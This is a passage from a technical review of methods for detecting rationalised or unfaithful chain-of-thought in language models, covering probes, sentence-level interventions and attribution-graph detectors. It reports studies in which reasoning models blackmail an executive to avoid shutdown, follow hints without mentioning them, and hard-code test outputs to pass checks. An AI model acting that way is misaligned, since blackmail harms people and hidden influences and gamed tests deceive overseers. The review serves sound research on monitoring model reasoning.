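An answer that is present early can still change. On anachronisms, the probe was almost perfect, and replacing the reasoning with "..." changed only 2% to 14% of answers, but replacing it with a misleading argument changed 52% to 78%. The models could answer without the trace and still follow it when it supported a different answer. A probe for early answers therefore can't show on its own that a trace doesn't affect the final answer.

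Results for reasoning models are also weaker. In GPT-OSS 20B, the same probe was considerably less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than unrelated directions did. In the reasoning mode of Mendi and Bent's assistant, activations predicted the decision no better than the conversation's wording did until at least three-quarters of the way through the trace. The AUROC rose to 0.976 at the end, but the model may have written its decision down by then, so the probe may only be recovering the text.

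### Whether shape improves on one good probe

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* comes closest to a direct answer. It includes cases where the trace appears safe but the response is harmful. This mismatch between text and behaviour does not prove rationalisation. With false alarms limited to 5%, a single probe score and a classifier that used the whole series of scores each caught roughly 40% of these cases. The classifier did better in six of eight model-dataset combinations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

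The series helped much more where the single score was poor, with an average gain of 21.7 AUROC points. Part of that gain may come from correcting a badly calibrated probe. On one dataset, the single score for a Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.307, so reversing it would have given 0.693. The classifier that used the series reached 0.802 with the original training data and 0.933 after training on the new dataset.

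Reading more of the trace can also help a probe that ignores the order of the steps. Probes predicting harmful responses averaged an AUROC of 0.925 when they took the strongest signal across all tokens, and 0.720 when they used only the last token. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), a probe for wrong answers scored 0.787 at the first step, 0.800 at the last token, and 0.827 when its scores were averaged over all steps. That test had only 89 traces and concerned correctness rather than faithfulness, but it shows how averaging can produce a small gain that might be mistaken for an effect of the trace's shape.

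This evidence suggests that shape adds little to a probe at a well-chosen layer and position, but no study has made the comparison needed to test this conclusively. Such a study would choose the probe's layer and position on training data, then add an average over the whole trace, and only then add turning angles. Mirtaheri and Belkin's data would suit this comparison well because they include each model's own activations along the trace and labels obtained by rerunning the model without the hint.

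## Interventions that map which sentences depend on which

To test whether a model used a particular sentence to reach its answer, which probes do not show, researchers remove, replace or hide the sentence and measure what changes later in the trace. Repeating this for every sentence gives a dependency graph whose arrows represent measured effects rather than a reader's view of the logic. Researchers can then directly test the prediction that rationalised traces have sparse or broken graphs.

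### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed three ways to measure these effects. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and chose ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, giving 20 traces that averaged 144 sentences.

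Early answering, which cuts a trace short and forces an answer, misses sentences whose effects come later, such as a plan that the model has not yet carried out. Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish its reasoning. To test sentence S, they generate 100 continuations that keep S and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes some other sentence T in its place. They discard the cases where T means much the same as S, judged by the similarity of sentence embeddings, and compare the final answers:

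importance(S) = KL( p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S kept) )

Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of the continuations that keep sentence S and 20 in the rest, but answers 19 in only 30% of those that replace S. The importance of S is then 0.58.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four digits for each 6 and heads towards an answer of 20, which is wrong because the first 6 needs only three. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence does not reveal the sentence's effect, because the model has not done the conversion yet.

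When the model could continue reasoning before it answered, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had larger effects across the traces than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. When it was forced to answer without further reasoning, the calculations had the largest effects.

The same continuations can also be used to draw arrows from each sentence to the later sentences it affects. The effect of S on a later sentence is the chance that something similar to the later sentence appears when S stays, minus the chance when a different sentence replaces S. In a problem about page numbers, a calculation that ended in 89 raised the chance of "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24. Effects can be negative, as when a finished tally made a later recheck less likely. The estimates are noisy when few replacements differ from the original, and they take a lot of compute at 100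 continuations per sentence. They also include indirect effects through the sentences in between, so an arrow may not mark a direct logical step.

### Receiver heads

The second method looks for sentences that attract unusual amounts of attention. For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues average the attention that a sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. They then compute the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values stand far above the others:

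kurtosis = average of (r − r̄)⁴ / (average of (r − r̄)²)²

Here r is the attention that one sentence receives and r̄ is the mean over sentences. The kurtosis is about 8.1 if one of ten sentences receives all the attention, and 1 if five of them share it equally. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

Receiver heads mostly attend to plans, doubts and checks, which fits the resampling results. But sentences with high receiver-head scores had only slightly larger effects on later text, with a mean rank correlation of 0.22. The top 16 heads also agreed with one another only somewhat more than randomly chosen heads did, with an average correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.45.

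Disabling heads gave some causal evidence. On a set of problems that the intact model solved 64% of the time, disabling 512 receiver heads reduced accuracy to 28%, while disabling 512 other heads, matched by layer where possible, reduced it to 37%. With 256 heads the difference was small, at 49% against 53%. Because 512 is more than a quarter of the model's 1,920 heads, this experiment provides little evidence about any single sentence. According to the paper, a sentence's position in the trace also affects its score.

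### Blocking attention

The third method keeps the text unchanged and stops every later token from attending to one sentence, in all layers and heads. For each token in a later sentence, the researchers compute the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block, take its logarithm, and average over the sentence's tokens. One run of the model per blocked sentence is enough to measure that sentence's effects on all later ones. Because the later text stays fixed, the method should isolate direct effects better than resampling.

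In the base-16 problem, blocking showed links from sentence 12, which proposes rechecking the model's answer of 20, to two later sentences. Sentence 43 points out the conflict with 19, and sentence 66 explains the error.

Blocking and resampling agree only modestly. The two sets of effects correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but the mean rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Their argument is a fair defence of the methods as rough guides, but correlations this low give little reason to trust any individual dependency between sentences. If both kinds of effect fade with distance, as seems likely, that alone could explain some of the agreement. Blocking also puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training, and *ReasoningFlow*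 (2026) found that blocking scores don't match the links in the written argument well.

### Results on other models

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the first two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Plans and doubts again had the largest effects on the answer, and receiver heads again attended more to plans, doubts and checks. In the Qwen model, the most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention as in its base model, but the Llama model showed no such difference. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used receiver heads on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and also found that many influential sentences were plans or reflections. All three models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the results are not independent.

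*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer model, Qwen3-8B, that was not distilled from DeepSeek. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes each sentence in turn and measures how much less probable each later sentence becomes. It then fits a linear model in which each earlier sentence adds a fixed amount to the log probability of a later one. When every trial deletes only one sentence and the fit has no penalty term, that amount equals the observed drop in log probability.

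To compare methods, Wei and colleagues use each one to rank earlier sentences by their estimated influence on a later one, then delete the top-ranked sentences and record how far the later sentence's log probability falls. AttriCoT beat attention blocking in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. However, the test favors AttriCoT, which also produces its ranking by deleting sentences and measuring log probability. A comparison with resampling would be more informative.

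Wei and colleagues' matrices also show when a model relies on the question. Reliance is high at the start of a trace, falls as the reasoning builds up, and rises again between about 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think this rise occurs because the model is checking its answer against the question, but it could also occur if the model went back to the question to produce an answer without using its trace.

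### Chain strength

An author writing as angkul tested the broken-graph prediction directly in a project called *Topological Signatures of Deception*. The data are 218 traces from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, half labelled faithful and half unfaithful. For each trace, interventions give a matrix M, in which M(i, j) is the effect of sentence i on sentence j. Chain strength adds up the effects of each sentence on the next:

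chain strength = M(1, 2) + M(2, 3) + … + M(n − 1, n)

Mean chain strength was 0.68 for faithful traces and 0.40 for unfaithful ones, as predicted. This result comes from one author's preliminary project, and the write-up reports high variance, so the difference in means doesn't show how well chain strength would classify a single trace. The write-up also gives two different figures, 7.8% and "around 4%", for the share of receiver-head attention that goes to the biasing part of the prompt in unfaithful traces. If both refer to the same quantity, the second would reverse the finding, because it is lower than the 4.9% given for faithful traces.

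A small example shows what chain strength measures. Suppose a trace works out the areas of three rooms in separate sentences (12, 9 and 15 square metres) and adds them up in a fourth (36 square metres). Removing any of the first three sentences affects the total, but the rooms don't affect one another:

| Removed sentence | Effect on 2 | Effect on 3 | Effect on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
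| 2 | – | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.8 |

Chain strength is the sum of the diagonal entries, 0 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.8. In a linear argument, where each sentence builds on the one before, all three entries would be 0.8 and the total would be 2.4. A trace with no links would score 0. The measure therefore separates a linear argument from a disconnected one, but it gives a low score to three independent premises that support one conclusion, even though the conclusion depends on all three.

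Chain strength can also give a high score to a rationalisation. If sentence 2 builds on 1 and sentence 3 builds on 2, but the answer in sentence 4 ignores them all, chain strength is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6, twice the score of the room calculation. Starting at the answer and following the arrows backwards would be better, because it would reach all three premises in the room example and nothing in the rationalised trace. Real effects are rarely exactly zero, though, so this method would need a threshold for how large an effect counts as an arrow. Chain strength is also a plain sum, so longer traces will tend to score higher.

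### Several premises at once

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem with independent premises by using a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several sentences. For each step in the trace, a language model finds a smallest set of earlier steps from which that step follows. In the room example, one arrow would run from all three areas to the total. They then measure how much the model's predictions depend on these supporting steps (D₂) and how much on the rest of the earlier reasoning (D₁). Their unfaithfulness score is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

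To test the score, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer, told it that an expert endorsed the answer, and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. A secret outline of the solution instead raised the unfaithfulness of the whole trace, from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that combine several facts.

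These changes go in the expected direction, but D₁ and D₂ both measure dependence on earlier reasoning, with the question always visible. An answer taken straight from the question doesn't depend on that reasoning, so the score doesn't directly measure the shortcut that makes a trace a rationalisation.

The hypergraph also identifies off-path steps, which have no route to the answer. When Liu and colleagues removed all of these steps and had the model answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. The off-path steps were dispensable, but if a model can answer a question without any trace, removing on-path steps might change accuracy just as little.

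### When removed content comes back

When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the model often writes something similar a few lines later, and the removal then seems to have no effect. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly in *Thought Branches*. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of resamplings needed before its content stops reappearing. They also compute a stricter importance score using only continuations in which nothing similar appears anywhere later.

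Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. They used 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Under the ordinary importance score, all types of sentence looked about equally influential. Under the stricter score, plans were more influential than other types, while statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). These statements also disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling. Macar and colleagues suggest that they work more like rationalisations than causes, but don't treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no role inside the model.

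The result for plans is less secure. A continuation that never contains a blackmail plan is very unlikely to end in blackmail, so selecting for such continuations itself accounts for part of the effect.

Macar and colleagues also compared handwritten insertions with sentences the model might have written at that point. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as before following 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of its own. They conclude that artificial edits can understate how much a trace matters. On mathematics problems, however, the order reversed, with 9.2% for handwritten sentences and 32.3% for the model's own, so the conclusion may not apply to tests that insert errors into calculations.

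Macar and colleagues' study of hints is the most relevant to rationalisation. They selected 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a distilled DeepSeek model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked one trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of the trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often. They call this "nudged reasoning", a real but biased process.

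This supports Zaman and Srivastava's argument that a trace can carry a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. But every selected trace ended in the hinted answer, and any text that argues for an answer will make that answer more likely. Measuring how much of the gradual increase is due to the hint would require copying unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers.

### Decorative steps

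Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, ask how many steps have almost no effect on the answer. They call such steps decorative and measure them with the True-Thinking Score (TTS). For each step, they make small random changes to its numbers, force an immediate answer, and record the probability of the answer that the full trace gives. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

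TTS = ½ ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered| )

The first term measures whether the step is necessary, and the second measures whether it can support the answer when the other steps don't. Suppose altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are altered. The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21, whereas a test of necessity alone would give 0.02 and miss the step.

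On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High and low scores alternated within the same trace. On harder competition problems, only 6.4% of the steps from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored above 0.3.

These shares probably overstate how much of a trace is decorative, because the score relies on forced answers. A plan at the start of a trace can hardly change an answer forced immediately after it, even if the rest of the trace carries out the plan. Consistent with this, later steps tended to score higher. Altering numbers is also a poor way to test plans and doubts, which often contain no numbers, yet Bogdan and colleagues found that these sentences were the most influential.

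Zhao and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. The low-scoring steps were therefore unnecessary once the other steps existed, but they may have helped the model write those steps. Training a smaller Nemotron model on the shortened traces kept its accuracy at 88% and cut the average length from 732 to 488 tokens. This is a reduction of one third, not the 66% stated in the paper.

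They also steered models with a vector, the difference between the average activations of high-scoring and low-scoring steps. In cases where a Qwen model had ignored an altered step and still answered correctly, adding the vector to that step made the answer wrong 55.0% of the time, compared with 4.0% for a random vector of the same size, using the best layer for each method. In cases where an altered step had misled the model, subtracting the vector restored 55.7% of the correct answers, compared with 26.9% for a random vector. The effect was far weaker in a Llama model, where on one dataset subtraction restored 54.2% and a random vector restored 47.9%. Steering therefore seems to partly control whether some models use a step, although Jia and Mu had little success with a similar approach on Gemma.

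### Used but replaceable

If removing a step doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used that step, or it may have used it originally and found the same information another way after the removal. In the triangle problem, a model might read the hypotenuse, 13, from its trace and add it to 5 and 12 to get 30. If someone deletes that sentence, the model can recalculate 13 from the two legs in the question and still answer 30, even though it used the sentence in the original run.

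Repetition within the trace has the same effect. If two sentences both state that the hypotenuse is 13, deleting either one alone doesn't change the answer, but deleting both might. Any method that removes one sentence at a time would give each a score of zero. AttriCoT has a version that also deletes pairs, but its linear model cannot represent that either sentence is enough. The second term of the TTS helps when the duplicate comes earlier in the trace, and the stricter score in *Thought Branches* helps when the content comes back later. Neither removes the question itself, so the model can often recompute the missing step from it.

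Substitution should be easiest on easy problems, and Jia and Mu's data fit this. Altered numbers misled the model in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school problems, but in 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. A model that can solve the whole problem internally may ignore the text from the start or use it only while it looks right, and either would make the rate low.

Interventions are therefore better at showing that a model used a sentence than at showing that it didn't. If changing a sentence changes the answer in a predictable way, for example from 30 to 33 when 13 becomes 16, the model must have used the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the sentence may still have contributed to the original answer.

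### Whether the answer passes through the trace

Instead of testing single sentences, Jia and colleagues compare the whole trace with the question as sources of the answer. They block the answer's attention to one or the other and measure how much the answer's probabilities change. With P, C and A again standing for prompt, trace and answer, the two measures are:

- Direct effect of the prompt: KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )
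- Necessity of the trace: KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

If the answer passes through the trace, the first should be small and the second large. The necessity measure ranked Qwen3-8B and a distilled DeepSeek model in the wrong order. Redundancy may explain this, since a model that normally uses its trace may be able to answer from the question when the trace is blocked. The direct-effect measure was also unreliable when the model was almost certain of its answer.

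Jia and colleagues therefore prefer a gradient-based measure. For each token, they calculate how strongly a tiny change in its input vector would affect the answer's loss, then find the shares of this total sensitivity that come from the prompt and the trace. If the totals are 2 for the prompt, 6 for the trace and 2 for the answer's own tokens, the prompt's share is 20% and the trace's is 60%. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024), an earlier paper, used a related gradient method and found that traces tended to be more effective when their influence on the answer grew from step to step.

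The gradient shares ranked the two models correctly, but a measure unrelated to faithfulness would do so half the time. The shares are also sums over tokens, so a longer trace can get a larger share just because it has more tokens.

A more direct test uses a hint that appears in both the prompt and the trace. Jia and colleagues change its value in one place at a time and compare the effects on the answer:

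(effect of changing the trace − effect of changing the prompt) / (sum of the two effects)

A value of 1 means only the hint in the trace matters, and −1 means only the hint in the prompt does. A small Gemma model was trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the value became increasingly negative, so the model was learning to take the hint straight from the prompt. Three of the four modified training methods kept the value near or above zero. One of these, CoT Gradient, lets only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the changes in the model's weights.

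The modified training mostly made shortcuts more visible and did not always prevent them. In a code-repair task, models learned under every training method to pass the visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, but their traces showed this far more often after CoT Gradient and two of the other methods. In a mathematics experiment with no hints in training, the model trained with CoT Gradient later followed wrong hints about as often as the model given ordinary training. About 90% of the CoT Gradient model's hint-following traces contained some sign of the hint, while that share fell under ordinary training.

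A proof in *CASE* (2026) makes explicit another limitation of blocking attention. The block removes only the direct path from the prompt to the answer. The model computed the trace's activations while it could still attend to the prompt, so they may contain a hint that the words never mention. If the hint affects the answer through those activations, the test would count that effect as passing through the trace. Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by copying the trace's text into a prompt without the hint, so that the model had to compute new activations from the words alone.

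## Comparisons of the written argument with the internal computation

Interventions can show that an answer depends on a trace, but a faithful trace must also describe how the model reached the answer. Checking this requires records of the written argument and the model's internal computation, and a way to compare them.

Identifying a rationalised trace requires comparing its text with the model's internal computation. Suppose a model recalls the perimeter of the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm without calculating it. If it writes "I remember that this triangle has a perimeter of 30 cm", the trace is faithful. If it instead writes out steps that find the hypotenuse and add up the sides, the trace is rationalised. The shape of the computation alone can't separate these cases, because the recall could look the same in both. The shape of the text alone isn't enough either, because a model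 that did the calculation could write the same steps.

Comparing the written argument with the internal computation is difficult because the argument consists of sentences, while the computation involves thousands of features spread over layers and tokens. A method has to translate one into the other, and a bad translation can make a faithful argument look unfaithful.

### How to build an attribution graph

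The record of the computation usually starts from an attribution graph. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built these graphs for Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, after attention has mixed information between tokens, a component called an MLP transforms each token's vector. The numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for each one, called a transcoder. It produces nearly the same output from the same input, but uses many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Some features respond to something recognisable, such as multiplication.

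The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. An arrow's weight is the activation of the feature at its start multiplied by the strength of the connection. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1 to the feature it points to.

These contributions add up exactly only because the method fixes the attention patterns from the original run. The graph can therefore show what passed between two tokens, but not why the model attended from one to the other. It also describes a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, which only approximates the original.

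### Predicting errors from the graph

Zhao and colleagues' method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), predicts whether a reasoning step is correct. It builds a graph for each step and keeps the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. A classifier then makes the prediction from the model's uncertainty, the activations and influence of the features, and measures of the graph's shape such as density and connectivity. A program checked the steps in Boolean logic and arithmetic for correctness, and a larger Llama model checked those in grade-school mathematics. The table gives the AUROCs.

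| Method | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Best method using output probabilities | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Best measure of the path across layers | 0.536 | 0.694 | 0.565 |
| Better of two probes | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |

CRV has a clear lead, though the probes may be a weak comparison. They used the average activation over a step and performed close to chance, whereas Sun and colleagues reached about 0.86 on whole solutions to grade-school problems with a Llama model of the same size. To catch 95% of the errors, CRV would also have to wrongly flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two sets.

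The classifier learns mostly task-specific patterns, so there seems to be no general shape that marks a faulty computation. It scored 0.570 on grade-school mathematics after training on arithmetic and 0.444 after training on Boolean logic, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three sets did nearly as well on arithmetic and mathematics as classifiers trained on each set alone, but scored only 0.652 on Boolean logic.

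Measures of shape, such as density and connectivity, also contributed the least. Leaving them out lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out the activations and influence of the features lowered it to 0.883. As with activation paths, the content of the computation was more informative than its geometry.

Zhao and colleagues then used the graphs to correct errors. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, multiplied by 7 too early, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to get 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

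These cases show that the features affect the output, but two successes are too few to show how often such repairs work. Suppressing a multiplication feature should make multiplication less likely whether or not the graph's shape indicates an error. The faulty step may well have been faithful, because the model wrote that it multiplied 7 by 14, and the active feature suggests that it did.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, found a clearer link between graph shape and correctness when a model answers questions from retrieved documents. They built graphs with tokens as nodes for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets. Correct answers had longer paths, denser connections and less concentration on a single node. Graph size does not obviously explain these differences, since larger graphs tend to have longer paths but lower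 density. A detector based on the graphs was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model to judge its own answer.

An intervention supports part of Guo and colleagues' explanation, that the model often turns to the documents before it has processed the question enough. On 667 questions with both useful and distracting passages, they strengthened attention within the question, weakened early attention to the documents, and strengthened the question's later influence on the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. However, they call the incorrect answers "unfaithful" even though their labels record only whether an answer is right.

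### The two graphs in CIE-Scorer

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, from May 2026, presents CIE-Scorer, a detector meant to measure the mismatch between the written argument and the internal computation directly. It analyzes traces that Llama 3.1 8B wrote, using the same model's activations, which avoids the problem of replay models.

CIE-Scorer first selects a few important tokens from each sentence, because tracing every token is expensive. It discards those that the model was almost certain to write. For each of the others, it substitutes a different token and lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. It then measures how far the sentence's meaning changes and how much the model's next predictions change. A weighted average of the two gives the token's necessity N. If H is the model's uncertainty about the token, and both are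 rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the token's importance is

I = N (1 + βH)

When β = 0.5, a token with N = 0.8 and H = 0.5 scores 1.0. A token with N = 0.2 and H = 1 scores only 0.3, so uncertainty alone does not make a token important.

Next, the method traces an attribution graph backwards from the last selected token in each sentence, using only features at the selected tokens. A graph neural network compresses each attribution graph into one vector, which becomes a node in the internal graph. The external graph also has one node per sentence. For each of these nodes, the method averages the model's layer 15 activations over the sentence, and a small network converts the average to the same format as the internal vectors.

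The same rule draws the arrows in both graphs. For a sentence i and a later sentence j, the weight is

A(i, j) = [1 if j comes directly after i, otherwise 0] + λ max(0, cos(x_i, x_j))

where x_i and x_j are the sentences' vectors. The method then rescales the arrows leaving each sentence so that their weights add up to 1.

This construction compares text with computation less directly than the names suggest. The external graph comes from activations, so both graphs describe the inside of the model. The arrows represent order and similarity, not dependence. Each sentence circuit includes only tokens from its own sentence, so it contains no route from the question or earlier sentences. A shortcut from the question to the answer could affect the activations but would not appear as a path in the internal graph.

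### The distance between the graphs

CIE-Scorer compares the graphs with the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein (FGW) distance, which combines differences between nodes with differences between arrows. It looks for the matching π of nodes that gives the smallest value of

Σ [ α (A₁(i, j) − A₂(k, l))² + (1 − α) |X₁(i) − X₂(k)|² ] π(i, k) π(j, l)

Here A₁ and A₂ contain the arrow weights, X₁ and X₂ contain the node vectors, and π(i, k) is the share of the total node weight matched between node i in one graph and node k in the other. All nodes in a graph have equal weight, and α sets the balance between arrows and nodes.

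In a small example, the external and internal graphs have two nodes each, and each node's vector is a single number. The external nodes have values 0 and 3, with an arrow of weight 1 from the first to the second. The internal nodes have values 0 and 4, with no arrow. The best matching puts 0 with 0 and 3 with 4, so the average squared difference between matched nodes is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Of the four ordered pairs of nodes (counting each node with itself), only one has a different arrow weight in the two graphs, so the structural difference is 1/4 = 0.25. With α = 0.5, the distance is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375.

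In CIE-Scorer, neighbouring sentences always have an arrow between them in both graphs, so a link between neighbours can be weaker in one graph but never missing. The search for the best matching can also hide differences in order. Suppose the external nodes have values 0 and 1, the internal nodes have values 1 and 0, and both graphs have an arrow from the first node to the second. Pairing the nodes in order gives 0.5, but pairing equal values gives 0.25, so the distance is 0.25. Since each circuit comes from a known sentence, the method could have compared each sentence directly with its own circuit.

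The distance also depends on training, which uses the expert labels from FaithCoT-Bench to reduce it for faithful traces and push it above a set margin for unfaithful ones. The networks could, for example, learn to detect wrong answers and move the two graphs apart for those traces. To show that the mismatch itself matters, the study would need classifiers trained on the circuits alone and on the sentence activations alone. Its ablations remove some arrows or the network that encodes the circuits, but keep the comparison between the two graphs.

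### Accuracy against simple guesses

CIE-Scorer's accuracy means little without the share of faithful traces in the test data. The shares for the whole of FaithCoT-Bench don't apply, because CIE-Scorer uses only the traces that Llama wrote. The scores that Shen and colleagues report for other detectors on those traces imply the counts in this table:

| Data | Llama traces | Unfaithful | Accuracy of always guessing the larger class | CIE-Scorer accuracy | CIE-Scorer F1 |
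|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 87 | 33 | 62.1% | 69.0% | 60.8% |
| Misconceptions | 90 | 39 | 56.7% | 78.0% | 71.5% |
| Algebra | 76 | 22 | 71.1% | 77.0% | 72.8% |
| Biomedicine | 28 | 20 | 71.4% | 78.0% | 79.7% |

The last two rows use the figures from the paper's main results. Its ablation table appears to swap the two datasets, giving algebra an accuracy of 78.0% and an F1 of 79.7%. If F1 refers to the unfaithful class, those two scores are possible together only when at least 43% of the test traces are unfaithful. The share is 29% in algebra and 71% in biomedicine, so the main results probably label the datasets correctly.

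The result on misconceptions is far above the simple guess, but the results on the other three datasets are only 6 or 7 points above it. Testing on every Llama trace would give a standard error of about 5 points for logic and algebra and 8 for biomedicine. The real uncertainty must be larger, because some traces were needed for training. The F1 on algebra is more encouraging, since flagging every trace as unfaithful would give only 45%. In biomedicine, however, flagging every trace would give 83%, which is higher than CIE-Scorer's 79.7%.

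The claim to the best performance on all four datasets also depends on which methods the paper includes in its comparison. Its scores for a language-model judge match those of a judge that checks single steps, but Shen and colleagues also tested a judge that reads the whole trace. That judge reached 73.6% accuracy on logic and 82.0% on algebra, compared with 69.0% and 77.0% for CIE-Scorer. Of the roughly 114 unfaithful Llama traces, 78 ended in a wrong answer, so detecting wrong answers would identify most of them.

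CIE-Scorer beat CRV on the two datasets where both could run, by 10 points on misconceptions and 14 on algebra. Comparing the written argument with the internal graph may explain some of this gain, because CRV uses only the internal graph. But the two methods also differ in how they select tokens, encode the graphs and classify traces.

The detectors transfer to new datasets less well than the paper's ratios suggest. Each ratio is the F1 on a new dataset divided by the F1 of a detector trained on that dataset. Training on misconceptions and testing on logic gave a ratio of 0.905, which corresponds to an F1 of about 55%. Flagging every logic trace as unfaithful would also give 55%. Training on biomedicine gave an F1 of about 63% on logic (a ratio of 1.036) and 59% on misconceptions (0.825). Flagging every trace would give 55% and 60%. Most transfers to or from algebra had ratios below 0.5.

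### Post-hoc and spurious traces

The most interesting result concerns the benchmark's two categories of unfaithful trace, post-hoc reasoning and spurious chains. The paper splits the FGW distance into a part for node content and a part for structure, then correlates each with the type of trace:

| Type of trace | Correlation with difference in node content | Correlation with difference in structure |
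|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Spurious | 0.24 | 0.61 |

Training used only the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful", so it did not impose this pattern directly. The result fits the idea that a rationalisation can be a complete argument whose steps lack support in the computation. It counts against the simpler prediction that rationalised traces have broken graphs.

The evidence is still thin. Llama's unfaithful traces include fewer than 50 cases of post-hoc reasoning if it is as common there as in the whole benchmark. The expert readers assigned the categories from the text, and a spurious chain often contains sentences with little in common, which would weaken the similarity arrows in the external graph before any comparison with the circuits. The paper interprets the content difference as missing internal support, but a test with planted hints would show whether the difference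 appears when a known cause has changed the answer.

### Written support and predictive dependence

Liu and colleagues (November 2026) compare how steps depend on each other in the written argument with how they depend on each other in the model's computation, which they measure through the model's predictions instead of its circuits. Their unfaithfulness score, D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), is the share of a step's dependence on earlier reasoning that falls outside its written support. A language model identifies that support.

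To calculate it, they record the model's prediction for each token in a step under three conditions: with the question and all earlier steps (F), with the question and only the supporting steps (S), and with the question alone (Q). The unsupported part is D₁ = KL(F ‖ S) and the supported part is D₂ = KL(S ‖ Q), each summed over the step's tokens.

Suppose the probability of the answer 30 is 0.9 with all the steps, 0.8 with the supporting steps and 0.3 with the question alone. If we treat every other answer as a single alternative, D₁ is 0.04 and D₂ is 0.53, so the score is 6%. A score this low means that almost all of the dependence follows the written argument.

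The score becomes unstable when the model doesn't need the trace. If the three probabilities are 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, the score is 56%. If they are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94, it is 0%. In both cases the model could answer from the question alone, so the total dependence, D₁ + D₂, would be a better sign of rationalisation than the score.

The controlled tests partly support the score. When the prompt endorsed the model's earlier answer, the unfaithfulness score rose for the final answer but not for the whole trace. On questions that combine several facts, the whole-trace score fell from 26.0% to 24.2%. When the prompt called the earlier answer wrong and the model changed it, both scores rose. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score can locate a hidden influence. But a hint in the prompt also makes the answer easier to predict without the steps, which would lower D₂ and raise the ratio even if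 D₁ stayed the same.

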